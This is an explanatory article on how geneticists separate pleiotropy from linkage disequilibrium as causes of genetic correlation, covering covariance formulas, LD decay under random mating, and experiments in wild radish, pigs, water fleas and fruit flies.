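# How geneticists tell pleiotropy from linkage disequilibrium, and which of their tests work on neural networks

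## Why two traits can be inherited together

Pleiotropy and linkage disequilibrium are the two genetic reasons why traits tend to pass together from parents to offspring. Pleiotropy means that one DNA variant affects two or more traits. Linkage disequilibrium (LD) means that variants at separate places in the genome occur together in a population more or less often than chance predicts. If one of those variants affects one trait and the other affects a second trait, the traits will tend to be correlated too. When a forester saves seed only from the tallest trees, the next generation is often thicker in the trunk as well as taller. Geneticists call this change in an unselected trait a correlated response.

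Tall trees may also be thick simply because they grow on good soil, in which case breeding from tall parents won't make the offspring thicker. The tree-breeding lecture notes *Genetic Correlations and Correlated Response* (2015) therefore split the correlation between two traits into a genetic and an environmental part. *A statistical framework for QTL hotspot detection* (Wu, Yang and Kao, 2021) quotes figures for cone number and branch quality in pines that show how one part can hide the other. (A QTL, or quantitative trait locus, is a stretch of genome where variation is associated with variation in a measured trait.) The observed correlation between the two traits was 0.013, but the genetic correlation was −0.196 and the non-genetic correlation was 0.189. A breeder who looked only at the observed correlation would think the traits were unrelated, yet selecting for more cones would shift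 branch quality in the opposite direction.

### From alleles to a genetic correlation

A locus is a place in the genome, and alleles, or variants, are the alternative DNA sequences that occur there. Most animals and many plants carry two copies of each locus, one from each parent. A gamete (an egg or a sperm) carries one copy, and two gametes join to make a new individual.

Suppose a locus has two alleles, a "plus" allele with frequency *p* and a "minus" allele with frequency *q* = 1 − *p*, and that replacing a minus allele with a plus allele raises a trait by an amount *a*. This amount is called the additive effect because a second plus allele adds the same amount again and the effects of different loci sum. Under random mating, individuals with two, one and no plus alleles make up *p*², 2*pq* and *q*² of the population. Their trait values differ from the population mean by 2*qa*, (*q* −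 *p*)*a* and −2*pa*. The average of the squared differences, weighted by the three frequencies, is 2*pqa*², which is the genetic variance the locus contributes to the trait.

Suppose the same plus allele also raises a second trait by *b* per copy. *Inference About Genetic Correlations* (Carey, 1988) follows the same steps for two traits, multiplying each group's difference on one trait by its difference on the other. In the notation used here, the result is 2*pqab*, the locus's contribution to the genetic covariance. The genetic correlation is the genetic covariance divided by the square root of the product of the two genetic variances. It measures how closely the additive parts of two traits vary together across the individuals of a population, on a scale from −1 to 1.

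### Linkage and linkage disequilibrium

Linkage and linkage disequilibrium are different things, despite their similar names. Two loci are linked if they lie near each other on the same chromosome and so tend to be inherited together. When a parent forms gametes, its paired chromosomes exchange segments, and this recombination can separate alleles that the parent received together. The recombination fraction *c* is the share of gametes in which the alleles at two loci have been separated. It is close to zero for loci that are very close together and 0.5 for unlinked loci.

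LD is a property of a population. For two loci, its measure *D* is the frequency of a type of gamete minus the product of the frequencies of the alleles in it. When the plus allele has a frequency of 0.6 at one locus and 0.3 at the other, random combination would produce both in 0.18 of gametes. If 0.25 of gametes carry both, *D* is 0.07. A negative *D* means that the two plus alleles occur together less often than expected by chance.

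Tightly linked loci can have a *D* of zero. One parent may have received plus alleles at both loci from its mother and minus alleles at both from its father. Nearly all of its gametes will be plus-plus or minus-minus, so within that family the alleles are inherited together. Another parent may have received plus-minus from one side and minus-plus from the other, and its gametes will mostly repeat those combinations. If both kinds of parent are equally common, the associations cancel across the population. Conversely, loci on different chromosomes can be in LD. Veller and Coop (2024), in *Interpreting population- and family-based genome-wide association studies in the presence of confounding*, list the mixing of populations with different allele frequencies, mating between similar individuals, and natural selection among the causes. Some geneticists prefer the term "gametic phase disequilibrium",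 which doesn't mention linkage.

### Two causes in one formula

Add up all the effects that the alleles in one gamete have on trait 1, and do the same for trait 2. Across the gametes of a population, the covariance between these two totals collects one term for every pairing of a locus that affects trait 1 with a locus that affects trait 2. When locus *i* pairs with itself, the term is *p*ᵢ*q*ᵢ*a*ᵢ*b*ᵢ. When it pairs with a different locus *j*, the term is *D*ᵢⱼ*a*ᵢ*b*ⱼ, because *D* is the covariance between carrying the plus allele at one locus and carrying it at the other. Every individual comes from two gametes, and under random mating the contents of one are independent of the contents of the other, so the covariance doubles:

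Genetic covariance = 2 Σ *p*ᵢ*q*ᵢ*a*ᵢ*b*ᵢ + 2 Σ *D*ᵢⱼ*a*ᵢ*b*ⱼ

The term with *p* and *q* sums over all loci and is the part due to pleiotropy, because a locus contributes only if both of its effects, *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ, are nonzero. The term with *D* sums over all ordered pairs of different loci and is the part due to LD. The pairs are ordered because locus 1's effect on trait 1 times locus 2's effect on trait 2 is a different product from locus 2's effect on trait 1 times locus 1's effect on trait 2.

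More general formulas also divide the genetic covariance into a pleiotropy term and an LD term. Lande (1984), in *The genetic correlation between characters maintained by selection, linkage and inbreeding*, builds the genetic covariance from the covariances of allelic effects within gametes. *Quantifying the common genetic variability of bacterial traits* (2023) multiplies the loci's effects on one trait by a matrix of covariances between loci, then by their effects on the other trait. The diagonal entries of that matrix yield the pleiotropy term, and the off-diagonal entries yield the LD term. If mates resemble each other, the covariance also includes terms for alleles that an individual received from different parents. These terms are zero under random mating.

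Pleiotropy and LD can produce the same genetic correlation, as two example populations show. In the first, a single pleiotropic locus has both alleles at a frequency of 0.5, with effects *a* and *b*. The pleiotropy term is 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × *ab*, or 0.5*ab*, and there is no LD term. In the second, one locus affects only trait 1, by *a*, and another affects only trait 2, by *b*. All alleles again have a frequency of 0.5, and LD is complete, so half of the gametes are plus-plus, half are minus-minus, and *D* is 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25. The pleiotropy term is zero. The LD term has one nonzero product and equals 2 × 0.25 × *ab*, which is also 0.5*ab*. The genetic variances match as well, so with positive effects the genetic correlation is 1 in both populations.

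| Share of individuals | Population with one pleiotropic locus | Population with two loci in complete LD | Trait 1, from the mean | Trait 2, from the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | plus / plus | plus-plus / plus-plus | +*a* | +*b* |
| 1/2 | plus / minus | plus-plus / minus-minus | 0 | 0 |
| 1/4 | minus / minus | minus-minus / minus-minus | −*a* | −*b* |

The traits have the same joint distribution in both populations, so no statistic computed from that generation's trait values can distinguish the two. Comparing parents with their offspring, a standard way to estimate genetic covariance, does not help either. A parent passes on one of its two copies of each locus at random, so the covariance between a parent's trait 1 and its offspring's trait 2 is half the genetic covariance, 0.25*ab*, in both populations and at any recombination fraction.

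Weaker correlations are just as ambiguous. If *D* in the two-locus population were 0.10 instead of 0.25, the genetic correlation would be 0.4. Pleiotropy can produce the same correlation without any LD. Carey shows that when all loci have equal effects and equal allele frequencies, the correlation depends only on how many loci the traits share. For example, if each trait has five loci and two of them are shared, the correlation is 0.4. Looking at one region of the genome at a time doesn't remove the ambiguity. *Maintenance of Complex Trait Variation* points out that a local genetic covariance may come from variants that affect both traits or from two sets of variants in LD with each other.

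### Shared loci without a correlation

Two traits can share genetic causes and still have a genetic correlation of zero, because each product in the covariance formula can be positive or negative. An allele that raises both traits adds to the covariance, and an allele that raises one while lowering the other subtracts from it. Lynch and Walsh (1998) note that even strong pleiotropy may not produce a strong correlation if the effects at different loci cancel.

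Wu and colleagues give an example with two unlinked loci that each affect both traits. The loci have effects of 5 and 2 on trait 1, and 2 and −5 on trait 2. With equal allele frequencies, their contributions to the genetic covariance are proportional to 5 × 2 = 10 and 2 × (−5) = −10. These cancel, so the genetic correlation is zero even though the traits share every locus. If the −5 were 5, the correlation would be 0.69.

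Pleiotropy and LD can also cancel each other. A locus that raises both traits by 1 and has allele frequencies of 0.5 contributes 0.5 to the covariance. If a second locus raises only trait 2, by 2, and *D* between the two loci is −0.125, the LD term is 2 × (−0.125) × 1 × 2 = −0.5, and the total covariance is zero.

Carey doubted that alleles with opposite effects on two traits mattered much biologically, so he simulated 25 loci that each affected both traits in the same direction, using 10,000 sets of allele frequencies. When the loci had the same ranking by effect size for both traits, the genetic correlation averaged 0.98. When he randomly shuffled the ranking for the second trait, the average was 0.88 if all loci had nearly equal effects. It fell to 0.44 if a few loci dominated each trait, with single runs ranging from 0.10 to 0.89. The correlation can therefore be low even when no locus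 has opposite effects on the two traits, but without LD it can't be exactly zero, because a sum of positive products is always positive.

The doubt about opposite signs now looks too strong. *Pleiotropy or linkage?* (Chebib and Guillaume, 2021) mentions variants associated with a higher risk of ankylosing spondylitis, an inflammatory disease of the spine, and a lower risk of rheumatoid arthritis. Pleiotropy with opposite signs would produce this pattern, though the pattern doesn't prove that a single variant causes both effects.

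Carey worried that researchers studying growth and ageing could misread a low genetic correlation. If the same loci act throughout development, but those with large effects early on have small effects later, the genetic correlation between a trait in childhood and the same trait in adulthood will be low, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that new genes had switched on. With more than two traits, researchers can also make the opposite error and infer a common locus where there is none. Carey describes four traits in which each pair shares its own set of loci but no locus affects all four. The correlations can all be about equal, and a factor analysis, which explains many correlations with a few underlying variables, will then find one strong general factor. He recommends separating the claim that the same genes physically underlie two traits from the claim that an allele's effect on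 one trait predicts its effect on the other, and without LD the genetic correlation measures the second.

### Why the cause matters

For a single generation of selection, the forester can ignore why the traits are correlated, because the covariance determines the correlated response whatever its source. The cause matters when someone wants to change one trait without the other, or to know whether the correlation will last.

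If LD is the cause, the wanted combination is possible. Recombination produces gametes that carry the plus allele for height without the plus allele for girth, and the breeder can select them. Random mating also weakens the association. *Detection of multiple quantitative trait loci and their pleiotropic effects*, a study of pigs, notes that even a perfect association between alleles at two linked loci shrinks in later generations. LD eventually vanishes unless something keeps renewing it, such as selection, migration or the pairing of similar mates.

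Recombination between loci cannot separate the two effects of a single pleiotropic variant, and neither can a gene therapy that "repairs" the variant. If one of the spondylitis variants itself protects against arthritis, repairing it will remove that protection too. If the two effects come from neighbouring variants, a therapy could target one and leave the other alone.

Pleiotropy, however, lasts only as long as the variants and their effects do, and the correlation it produces can change a good deal in the meantime. When the frequency of a plus allele rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the factor 2*pq* drops from 0.5 to 0.18, and it reaches zero when the allele has replaced its alternative. In the example from Wu and colleagues, one locus has effects of 5 and 2 on the two traits, the other has effects of 2 and −5, and the genetic correlation starts at zero. If selection fixes the plus allele at the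 first locus, only the second still varies, and the correlation becomes −1. An initial correlation of zero therefore doesn't mean that a breeder can safely treat the traits separately.

The size of a correlation can hint at its cause if we know the population's history. Lande modelled a large population in which no locus affected both traits and natural selection strongly favoured individuals whose traits matched. With ten loci per trait and free recombination between loci for different traits, selection maintained a genetic correlation of only 0.028. When the loci were completely linked in pairs, one for each trait, selection maintained a correlation of 0.627. Lande concluded that tightly linked loci behave almost like a smaller number of pleiotropic ones.

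Chebib and Guillaume tested that equivalence in simulations of 5,000 individuals over 50,000 generations and found that it depends on the mutation rate. At a low rate, which they consider more realistic, 120 pleiotropic loci maintained a correlation of 0.61, while 120 pairs of completely linked loci maintained only 0.03. One mutation at a pleiotropic locus can shift both traits in the favoured direction, whereas a linked pair requires two mutations, one at each locus. When the mutation rate was a hundred times higher, the correlations were similar, at 0.68 for pleiotropic loci and 0.64 for linked pairs. In a large population that has mated at random for a long time, a strong genetic correlation is therefore more likely to come from pleiotropy than from linked loci.

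Many genetic experiments instead use populations such as backcrosses, in which the experimenter crosses two inbred lines and mates the hybrids back to one of them. The hybrids inherit each chromosome as an intact block from one line. For two traits with one locus each, Wu and colleagues give the genetic correlation in a backcross as 1 − 2*c*, where *c* is the recombination fraction between the loci, or the negative of that if the effects point in opposite directions. Two separate loci therefore yield a correlation of 0.9 when *c* is 0.05. Even when *c* is 0.2, which is loose linkage, the correlation is 0.6, about the same as pleiotropy maintained in Chebib and Guillaume's simulations.

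## Random mating as a test: recombination breaks up linkage disequilibrium

In a backcross, recombination has had only one generation to separate two loci, so even loosely linked loci can look like a single pleiotropic one. If a population mates at random and nothing else disturbs it, LD shrinks by a fixed fraction every generation, and so does any correlation that depends on it, but a correlation due to pleiotropy does not change. A geneticist can therefore let a population mate at random for several generations, measure the traits again, and see whether the correlation has dropped.

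### How fast linkage disequilibrium decays

*Linkage Disequilibrium and Its Expectation in Human Populations* (Sved) credits Robbins with introducing the measure *D* in 1918. The first calculations for two loci date from the same time. According to *One Hundred Years of Linkage Disequilibrium* (Sved and Hill, 2018), they indicated that a population should settle into a state where the alleles at one locus are independent of the alleles at the other.

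Take two loci whose plus alleles have frequencies *p*₁ and *p*₂, and let *x* be the frequency of plus-plus gametes. A gamete of the next generation can form in two ways. With probability 1 − *c* it carries a combination that the parent received intact in one gamete, and the chance that this combination is plus-plus is *x*. With probability *c* it carries one allele from each of the two gametes that made the parent. Under random mating those two gametes are independent, so the chance of a plus allele at both loci is *p*₁*p*₂. The new frequency of plus-plus gametes is therefore

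*x*′ = (1 − *c*)*x* + *c* *p*₁*p*₂

Subtracting *p*₁*p*₂ from both sides leaves the new *D* on the left and (1 − *c*) times the old *D* on the right. The same step applies in every generation, so after *t* generations

*D*(*t*) = *D*(0)(1 − *c*)ᵗ

In the earlier example, the plus alleles had frequencies of 0.6 and 0.3, a quarter of gametes carried both, and *D* was 0.07. If the loci are unlinked, the frequency of plus-plus gametes in the next generation is 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.215, and *D* is 0.035. *Linkage disequilibrium measures for fine-scale mapping of disease loci are revisited* lists constant allele frequencies and a constant recombination fraction among the formula's conditions. The formula also assumes a large population with no selection.

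| Recombination fraction *c* | *D* left after nine generations | Generations needed to halve *D* |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (unlinked) | 0.2% | 1 |
| 0.2 | 13% | about 3 |
| 0.1 | 39% | about 7 |
| 0.05 | 63% | about 14 |
| 0.01 | 91% | about 69 |
| 0.001 | 99% | about 693 |

Geneticists measure distance along a chromosome in centimorgans (cM), and over short distances 1 cM corresponds to a recombination fraction of 0.01.

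Each pair of loci in the covariance formula has its own *D* and *c*, so the LD part of a genetic covariance is a sum of terms that shrink at different rates. The terms for unlinked loci shrink fastest. The pleiotropy part depends only on allele frequencies and effects, which recombination doesn't change.

The two populations from the previous section start with identical trait distributions and a genetic correlation of 1. Under random mating, the population with one pleiotropic locus keeps that correlation. In the other, each trait depends on a single locus, so the genetic variances don't change and the correlation falls in proportion to *D*. After nine generations it is 0.002 if the two loci are unlinked and 0.39 if *c* is 0.1, both easy to distinguish from 1. But it is still 0.91 if *c* is 0.01, and 0.99 if *c* is 0.001. Nine generations of random mating can therefore exclude unlinked and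 loosely linked loci as the cause of a correlation, but not tightly linked ones.

### Nine generations of wild radish

Conner (2002) tested this in wild radish in *Genetic mechanisms of floral trait correlations in a natural population*. The usual alternative was to cross two lines or species and map the QTLs for each trait in the descendants. Conner objected that such crosses don't represent the variation within a natural population and usually allow only one or two rounds of recombination. After two rounds, loci with a *c* of 0.1 still have 81% of their original *D*.

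Wild radish is a good plant for this test because it can't fertilise itself, as Weitzman (2002) mentions in *Radish correlations and constraints*. Recombination breaks up an association only in individuals that carry different alleles at both loci, and a self-fertilising population has few of those.

Conner kept two replicate populations of 300 plants each in a greenhouse and pollinated them by hand, at random, for nine generations. Hand pollination also removed selection by insects, which in the wild can favour particular combinations of traits by preferring some flower shapes or collecting more pollen from them. At the end, the correlations among the six floral traits he followed were unchanged, and the traits' means, variances and covariances had barely moved. The variances and covariances matter because LD among loci that affect the same trait contributes to that trait's variance, so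 a correlation could in principle stay the same while the covariance and the variances all fell together.

Of the six traits, filament length and corolla tube length were the most likely to show LD between their loci. The filament is the stalk that holds the pollen-bearing anther, and the corolla tube is the narrow lower part of the flower. Their relative lengths determine how far the anther sticks out. According to *Rapid Independent Trait Evolution despite a Strong Pleiotropic Genetic Correlation* (Conner, Karoly and colleagues, 2011), sweat bees, the most common visitors in the upper Midwest, remove the most pollen when the anther sticks out by an intermediate amount. This favours plants whose filament and tube lengths match, and such selection can build LD between the loci for the two lengths. Conner found no sign of LD even between these two traits, and concluded that pleiotropy causes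 the correlations.

The table supports him for unlinked loci. In an earlier breeding design with 50 fathers, four mothers per father and 1,133 offspring, the genetic correlation between filament and tube was 0.85 (standard error 0.06). If LD between unlinked loci had caused all of it, nine generations would have reduced it to about 0.002. With a *c* of 0.1, it would have dropped to 0.33. But with a *c* of 0.01, it would have dropped only to 0.78, a change hardly larger than the standard error.

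A rough calculation shows how closely linked loci must be for such an experiment to miss LD between them. If the correlations before and after random mating each have a standard error of 0.06, their difference has a standard error of about 0.085, and a drop must reach about 0.17 to be significant at the 5% level. If LD between pairs of linked loci caused the entire correlation, a drop that large in nine generations would require a recombination fraction of at least 0.024. Conner described the experiment's statistical power as considerable, so his standard errors may have been smaller. Even with standard errors of 0.03, the minimum would be about 0.011, and the experiment would miss LD between loci within about 1 cM of each other. The minimum is higher for the weaker correlations among the six traits, because the same percentage drop is a smaller absolute change.

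The same margin leaves room for a mixture of pleiotropy and LD. If pleiotropy accounted for 0.70 of the correlation and LD between unlinked loci for the other 0.15, the LD part would disappear completely and the drop could still be mistaken for noise. The experiment therefore rules out LD, at least between loosely linked loci, as the main cause of the strong correlations, but it doesn't show that LD contributed nothing.

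Drift, the random change in allele frequencies, is a smaller worry. In small populations it can alter a correlation or create new LD. Conner and colleagues estimated that each replicate had an effective size of about 600, meaning it would drift as fast as an idealised population of that size. This is twice the number of plants, as expected in theory when every plant leaves the same number of offspring. At that size, drift removes less than 1% of the genetic variance in nine generations.

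Conner's 2011 paper more cautiously attributes the correlation to "pleiotropy or extremely tight linkage". It argues that the distinction matters little for evolution, because loci that rarely recombine behave much like a single pleiotropic locus, though it also reports that selection could still make the two traits diverge. Treating the two causes as equivalent seems right for predicting the next few dozen generations, but it is wrong for explaining where the correlation came from, since Chebib and Guillaume found that at realistic mutation rates even completely linked pairs of loci maintain far less correlation than pleiotropic loci do.

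Their result also strengthens Conner's original conclusion. His radishes came from a natural population in New York that had been outcrossing long before he collected it. Over 500 generations, chance LD between loci 1 cM apart would fall to under 1% of its starting value. Only selection could have kept the association strong at that distance, so pleiotropy is the more likely explanation, but part of the evidence for it comes from population history and simulation, not from his experiment.

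In cotton, by contrast, LD seems to cause at least part of the trade-off between yield and fibre strength. Breeders crossed two parent lines, let the descendants intercross for five generations, and obtained 9% more yield with no loss of fibre strength. Five generations of random mating remove 97% of *D* between unlinked loci and 41% when *c* is 0.1.

### Shuffling the alleles in a simulation

In a simulation, the researcher knows which alleles every individual carries and can shuffle them among individuals at random, one locus at a time, instead of waiting for recombination. This sets *D* to roughly zero for every pair of loci without changing allele frequencies, even for pairs that would take thousands of generations to separate in a greenhouse. The covariance that remains is due to pleiotropy, and the difference between the covariance before and after the shuffle is due to LD.

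do O and Whitlock (2023), in *The evolution of genetic covariance and modularity*, used the method on populations of 1,000 simulated individuals with four traits and 20 genes. Every ten generations the trait values that selection favoured shifted a little. In some populations they shifted together for all four traits, and in others they shifted independently. After about 5,000 generations of this, the populations with shared shifts had a much larger genetic covariance between traits, around 16 times as large when reproduction was sexual and 19 times when it was asexual. do O and Whitlock shuffled the alleles at 50 time points in each of 500 replicate populations and found that pleiotropy accounted for most of the covariance.

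The covariance from LD was smaller and negative. Near the favoured trait values in their model, fitness falls more steeply the further a trait is from those values, so once an individual has some alleles that push its traits in one direction, more of them help it less. Such selection tends to make alleles that push in the same direction occur together less often than they would by chance. This negative LD partly offset the positive covariance from pleiotropy, so shuffling made the total covariance larger.

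In experiments like Conner's, random mating may therefore raise a correlation if LD has been opposing the effect of pleiotropy, so a rise is as much a sign of LD as a fall. If the two cancelled exactly, random mating would make uncorrelated traits correlated.

Nobody can perform the full shuffle on living organisms, because it requires knowing every locus that affects the traits. Random mating approximates it well for unlinked loci but poorly for neighbouring ones.

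### Using the decay formula backwards in pigs

If a population has been mating among itself for a known number of generations, the formula also gives an upper limit on the association that could remain between two loci. Geneticists can then compare that limit with the association they observe. *Detection of multiple quantitative trait loci and their pleiotropic effects* did this for fatness and growth in three pig populations, which had been closed to outside animals for at least 10, 15 and 16 generations.

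The researchers located QTLs on chromosomes 4 and 7. For each QTL, they estimated the separate effects of an animal's paternal and maternal copies on several traits. They then calculated the allelic correlation, which measures how closely a copy's effect on one trait matches its effect on another. To find the highest correlation that LD could produce, they assumed that two separate loci were perfectly associated when the population was founded. After 15 generations with a *c* of 0.01, the correlation could be no higher than 0.99¹⁵, or 0.86. A higher observed correlation would mean that the loci are less than 1 cM apart or that there is only one locus.

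| Population and traits | Ceiling for loci 1 cM apart | Ceiling for loci 2 cM apart | Observed allelic correlations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 generations; two measures of back fat | 0.86 | not given | 0.90 to 0.94 |
| 10 generations; three measures of fat | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.77 to 0.92 |
| 16 generations; growth before the test period and over the whole life | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.87 and 0.94 |
| 16 generations; growth before and during the test period | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.41 and 0.64 |

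In the first population, every correlation exceeded the ceiling on both chromosomes. In the second, the results were mixed, and some correlations fell below even the 2 cM ceiling, though the researchers still judged a single pleiotropic locus likely. In the third, the correlation between growth before the test and growth over the whole life exceeded the ceiling, but this is unsurprising because lifetime growth includes growth before the test. The correlation between the two periods that don't overlap was well below the ceiling.

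A 1 cM window is narrow compared with those in ordinary QTL studies. The paper cites an average uncertainty of 15.6 cM around more than 200 mapped QTLs. The researchers call their cut-off somewhat arbitrary, and its reliability depends on the formula's assumptions. Commercial breeders select for growth and leanness, and selection can maintain associations that should have decayed according to the formula. The estimates may also be too high. Two measures of fat on the same pig share much of their non-genetic variation, and with only 10 or 11 fathers per population, this can make an allele's estimated effects on the two measures look more alike than its true effects are.

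An allelic correlation below the ceiling is not evidence for either pleiotropy or linkage disequilibrium. Different alleles of a pleiotropic locus may affect the two traits in different proportions or with different signs, which makes the correlation low even without a second locus.

### Lakes with more and less sex

The water flea *Daphnia pulicaria* can reproduce sexually or asexually. A female that reproduces asexually passes on her whole genome intact, so alleles at different loci stay together even if they are on different chromosomes. Recombination separates them only when she reproduces sexually. Populations in different lakes reproduce sexually at different rates, so comparing them is a natural version of the random mating experiment.

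Dudycha, Snoke-Smith and Alía (2012), in *Correlated responses to clonal selection in populations of Daphnia pulicaria*, compared populations from four lakes in Michigan. In Bristol and Little Long, 6% of clones never invested in sexual reproduction, compared with 36% in Pine and 45% in Warner. If pleiotropy causes the correlations between body size and other traits, a population's history of sex should not affect how much those traits shift under selection for size. If the correlations come from loci that happen to be linked, the traits should shift less in the lakes with frequent sex, where recombination has had more opportunity to separate those loci.

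Selection for well-matched traits complicates the prediction. Sex breaks up good combinations of alleles, but it also creates them, and a water flea with a good combination can then clone herself. If sex creates more good combinations than it breaks up, correlated responses should be larger where sex is frequent.

Dudycha and colleagues raised clones from each lake under the same conditions, measured body length at maturity in about 1,300 of them, and kept the 10 largest and 10 smallest per lake (nine in one group). In the lakes with frequent sex, the large and small groups differed significantly more in body length at the fourth clutch, total offspring and adult growth rate. The researchers inferred that selection is a key cause of the correlations, but allowed that pleiotropy may contribute.

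Their averages for offspring leave room for a simpler reading:

| Lake | Sex | Large minus small clones, length at maturity (mm) | Large minus small clones, offspring in four clutches | Extra offspring per mm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bristol | frequent | 0.33 | 29.2 | 88 |
| Little Long | frequent | 0.35 | 25.4 | 73 |
| Pine | less frequent | 0.25 | 11.0 | 44 |
| Warner | less frequent | 0.11 | 11.9 | 108 |

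The large and small clones from Bristol and Little Long also differed more in body length, the trait under selection. Pleiotropy would produce a larger correlated response wherever the direct response was larger. The pattern disappears when we divide the correlated response by the direct response. Warner, with the least sex, then has the highest value and Pine the lowest. Dudycha and colleagues also found no significant difference between lakes in the slope relating offspring to size. The study is still evidence against chance linkage, because correlated responses remained strong where recombination had been frequent. With only two lakes of each kind, it provides little evidence for distinguishing selection from pleiotropy.

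### Where recombination can't do its work

Some stretches of chromosome hardly recombine. One cause is an inversion, a segment that has broken out and been reinserted backwards. An individual with one inverted and one normal copy passes on very few recombinants of that segment, so variants far apart within it can have a *c* close to zero. If one affects colour and another affects size, they will still look like a single pleiotropic variant after random mating. A supergene is a block of genes that affects several traits and is inherited as a unit, and inversions are one way supergenes form.

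The second chromosome of the fruit fly *Drosophila mediopunctata* carries two sets of inversions in regions that don't overlap, and particular inversions in one region occur with particular inversions in the other. Earlier work had associated inversions on this chromosome with wing size and pigmentation. Uno, Rocha and Klaczko (2024), in *Long-Term Maintenance of Complex Chromosomal Inversion Polymorphism in Drosophila mediopunctata*, returned to a Brazilian national park to see whether the associations between inversions found there in the late 1980s had weakened.

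In females with different arrangements in both regions, the recombination fraction between the regions is about 0.003, compared with about 0.5 in females with matching arrangements. Males of this species don't recombine, so the average is 0.0015. Over the 339 generations that Uno and colleagues estimated had passed, recombination should have removed about 40% of *D* (0.9985³³⁹ ≈ 0.60), but the LD had stayed stable. They calculated that selection would offset recombination if flies with the recombinant combinations were about 4% less fit, although in their model the balance lasts only if flies with two different arrangements also have an advantage.

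The evidence for selection depends on how well we know the recombination rate. The rate's 95% confidence interval in females is 0.001 to 0.008, so between 26% and 84% of *D* could have remained without selection. If 84% had remained, the new sample of 145 males might not have revealed the loss. None of this matters much for the random mating test, because over nine generations in a laboratory without selection, these flies would keep nearly 99% of their *D*.

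Even without an inversion, selection can make the test fail if the experimenter doesn't prevent it. Suppose that selection adds a small amount *k* to *D* in each generation, and recombination then removes a fraction *c* of the total. *D* stops changing when it equals (1 − *c*)(*D* + *k*), which gives *D* = *k*(1 − *c*)/*c*. This is *k* for unlinked loci, where *c* is 0.5, and 99*k* for loci with a *c* of 0.01. Real selection doesn't add a constant amount, but the comparison shows why selection in Lande's model maintained so little correlation between freely recombining loci and so much between completely linked ones.

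A correlation that persists for centuries in the wild is weak evidence of pleiotropy, because selection or mating between similar individuals may have been renewing the LD. Random hand pollination stops both selection by pollinators and the preferential mating of similar plants. If either had been sustaining LD between unlinked loci in Conner's radishes, half of that LD would have disappeared in the first generation.

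## Artificial selection as a test: what correlated responses show

Under random mating, recombination acts on a correlation without selection. An experimenter can also impose selection by choosing each generation's parents for their trait values. The results show whether a correlated trait changes with the selected one, for how long, and whether selection can separate the two.

### The size of a correlated response

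Suppose a breeder selects on trait X and measures trait Y in the offspring. The expected change in the mean of Y is

CR(Y) = *i* · *h*(X) · *h*(Y) · *r*(A) · σ(P,Y)

- CR(Y) is the correlated response, the change in the mean of Y over one generation.
- *i* is the intensity of selection, which measures how far the chosen parents' mean for X lies from the population mean, in standard deviations of X.
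- *h*(X) and *h*(Y) are the square roots of the two heritabilities. A trait's heritability is the share of its observed variance that is additive genetic variance.
- *r*(A) is the genetic correlation (A stands for additive).
- σ(P,Y) is the standard deviation of Y as measured, with genetic and environmental variation together (P stands for phenotypic).

The formula follows from the direct response. Selection changes X by *i* · *h*(X) · σ(A,X), where σ(A,X) is the standard deviation of the additive part of X. For each unit of change in the additive part of X, the additive part of Y changes on average by *r*(A) · σ(A,Y)/σ(A,X), the slope of the regression of Y's additive part on X's. Multiplying the change in X by this slope cancels σ(A,X), and replacing σ(A,Y) with the equal quantity *h*(Y) · σ(P,Y) gives the formula.

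If a forester keeps seed from the tallest 5% of trees, the selection intensity, *i*, is 2.06. With a heritability of 0.36 for both height and girth, a genetic correlation of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 10 cm for girth, average girth will increase by 2.06 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 10 = 3.7 cm in the next generation.

The formula contains the genetic correlation but not its cause, so the test depends on later generations, in which the correlation can change. To track the correlation, an experimenter can select on X in one line and on Y in another, with equal intensity. The correlated response of Y in the first line, divided by its direct response in the second, is *r*(A) · *h*(X)/*h*(Y). The same ratio for X is *r*(A) · *h*(Y)/*h*(X). Multiplying the two ratios cancels the heritabilities and leaves the square of the genetic correlation.

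An experimenter can also select against the correlation, rather than selecting on one trait and watching the other. If two traits rise and fall together, the experimenter breeds from individuals that are high for one and low for the other.

### Moving radish traits apart

In wild radish, filament length and corolla tube length had a correlation of 0.85 ± 0.06 that persisted through nine generations of random mating. Conner and colleagues attributed this correlation to pleiotropy and selected against it by selecting on filament length minus tube length, which is how far the anther sticks out.

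They used 477 plants to found two lines selected for a larger difference, two selected for a smaller difference and two controls. Each line had 12 families per generation. They bred from the most extreme plant in each family in the selected lines, and from a random plant in each family in the controls. One set of three lines ran for eight generations and the other for nine. They measured 4,970 plants in all.

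| Set of lines | High line, filament minus tube (mm) | Control (mm) | Low line (mm) | High minus low, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight generations | 1.80 | 0.81 | 0.01 | 3.4 |
| Nine generations | 2.71 | 1.02 | −0.39 | 5.8 |

The paper's abstract rounds the last figure to six standard deviations and calls it a change relative to controls, but it is the distance between the high and low lines. The high line had moved 3.2 standard deviations from its control. Even so, some flowers looked unlike any Conner had seen among tens of thousands of plants from the same population. After nine generations, the two lengths had evolved in opposite directions, with filaments 1.12 mm longer and tubes 1.99 mm shorter in the high line than in the low line.

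Selection moved the trait means apart but hardly changed the genetic correlation. Estimates from the last generations ranged from 0.81 to 0.91 across the six lines, with no consistent difference between selected lines and controls.

This is possible because a correlation of 0.85 leaves some genetic variance in the difference between the traits. If both traits have a genetic variance of *V*, the variance of their sum is 2*V*(1 + *r*) and the variance of their difference is 2*V*(1 − *r*), which is zero only when *r* is 1. With *r* at 0.85, the variance of the difference is 0.15/1.85, or about 0.08, of the variance of the sum. For a given intensity and heritability, the response to selection is proportional to the genetic standard deviation, and the square root of 0.08 is about 0.28. Selecting on the difference would therefore produce about 28% of the response that selecting on the sum would.

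The correlation did slow evolution down. Conner and colleagues calculated that if each millimetre of filament or tube had made the same difference to a plant's reproductive success as in the experiment, the traits would have changed about five times as fast without any genetic covariance, and 11 times as fast if selection had favoured both in the same direction. But even at the speed of the nine-generation lines, radishes would need only 36 generations to match *Stanleya*, whose anthers stick out furthest among the 24 cabbage-family species compared.

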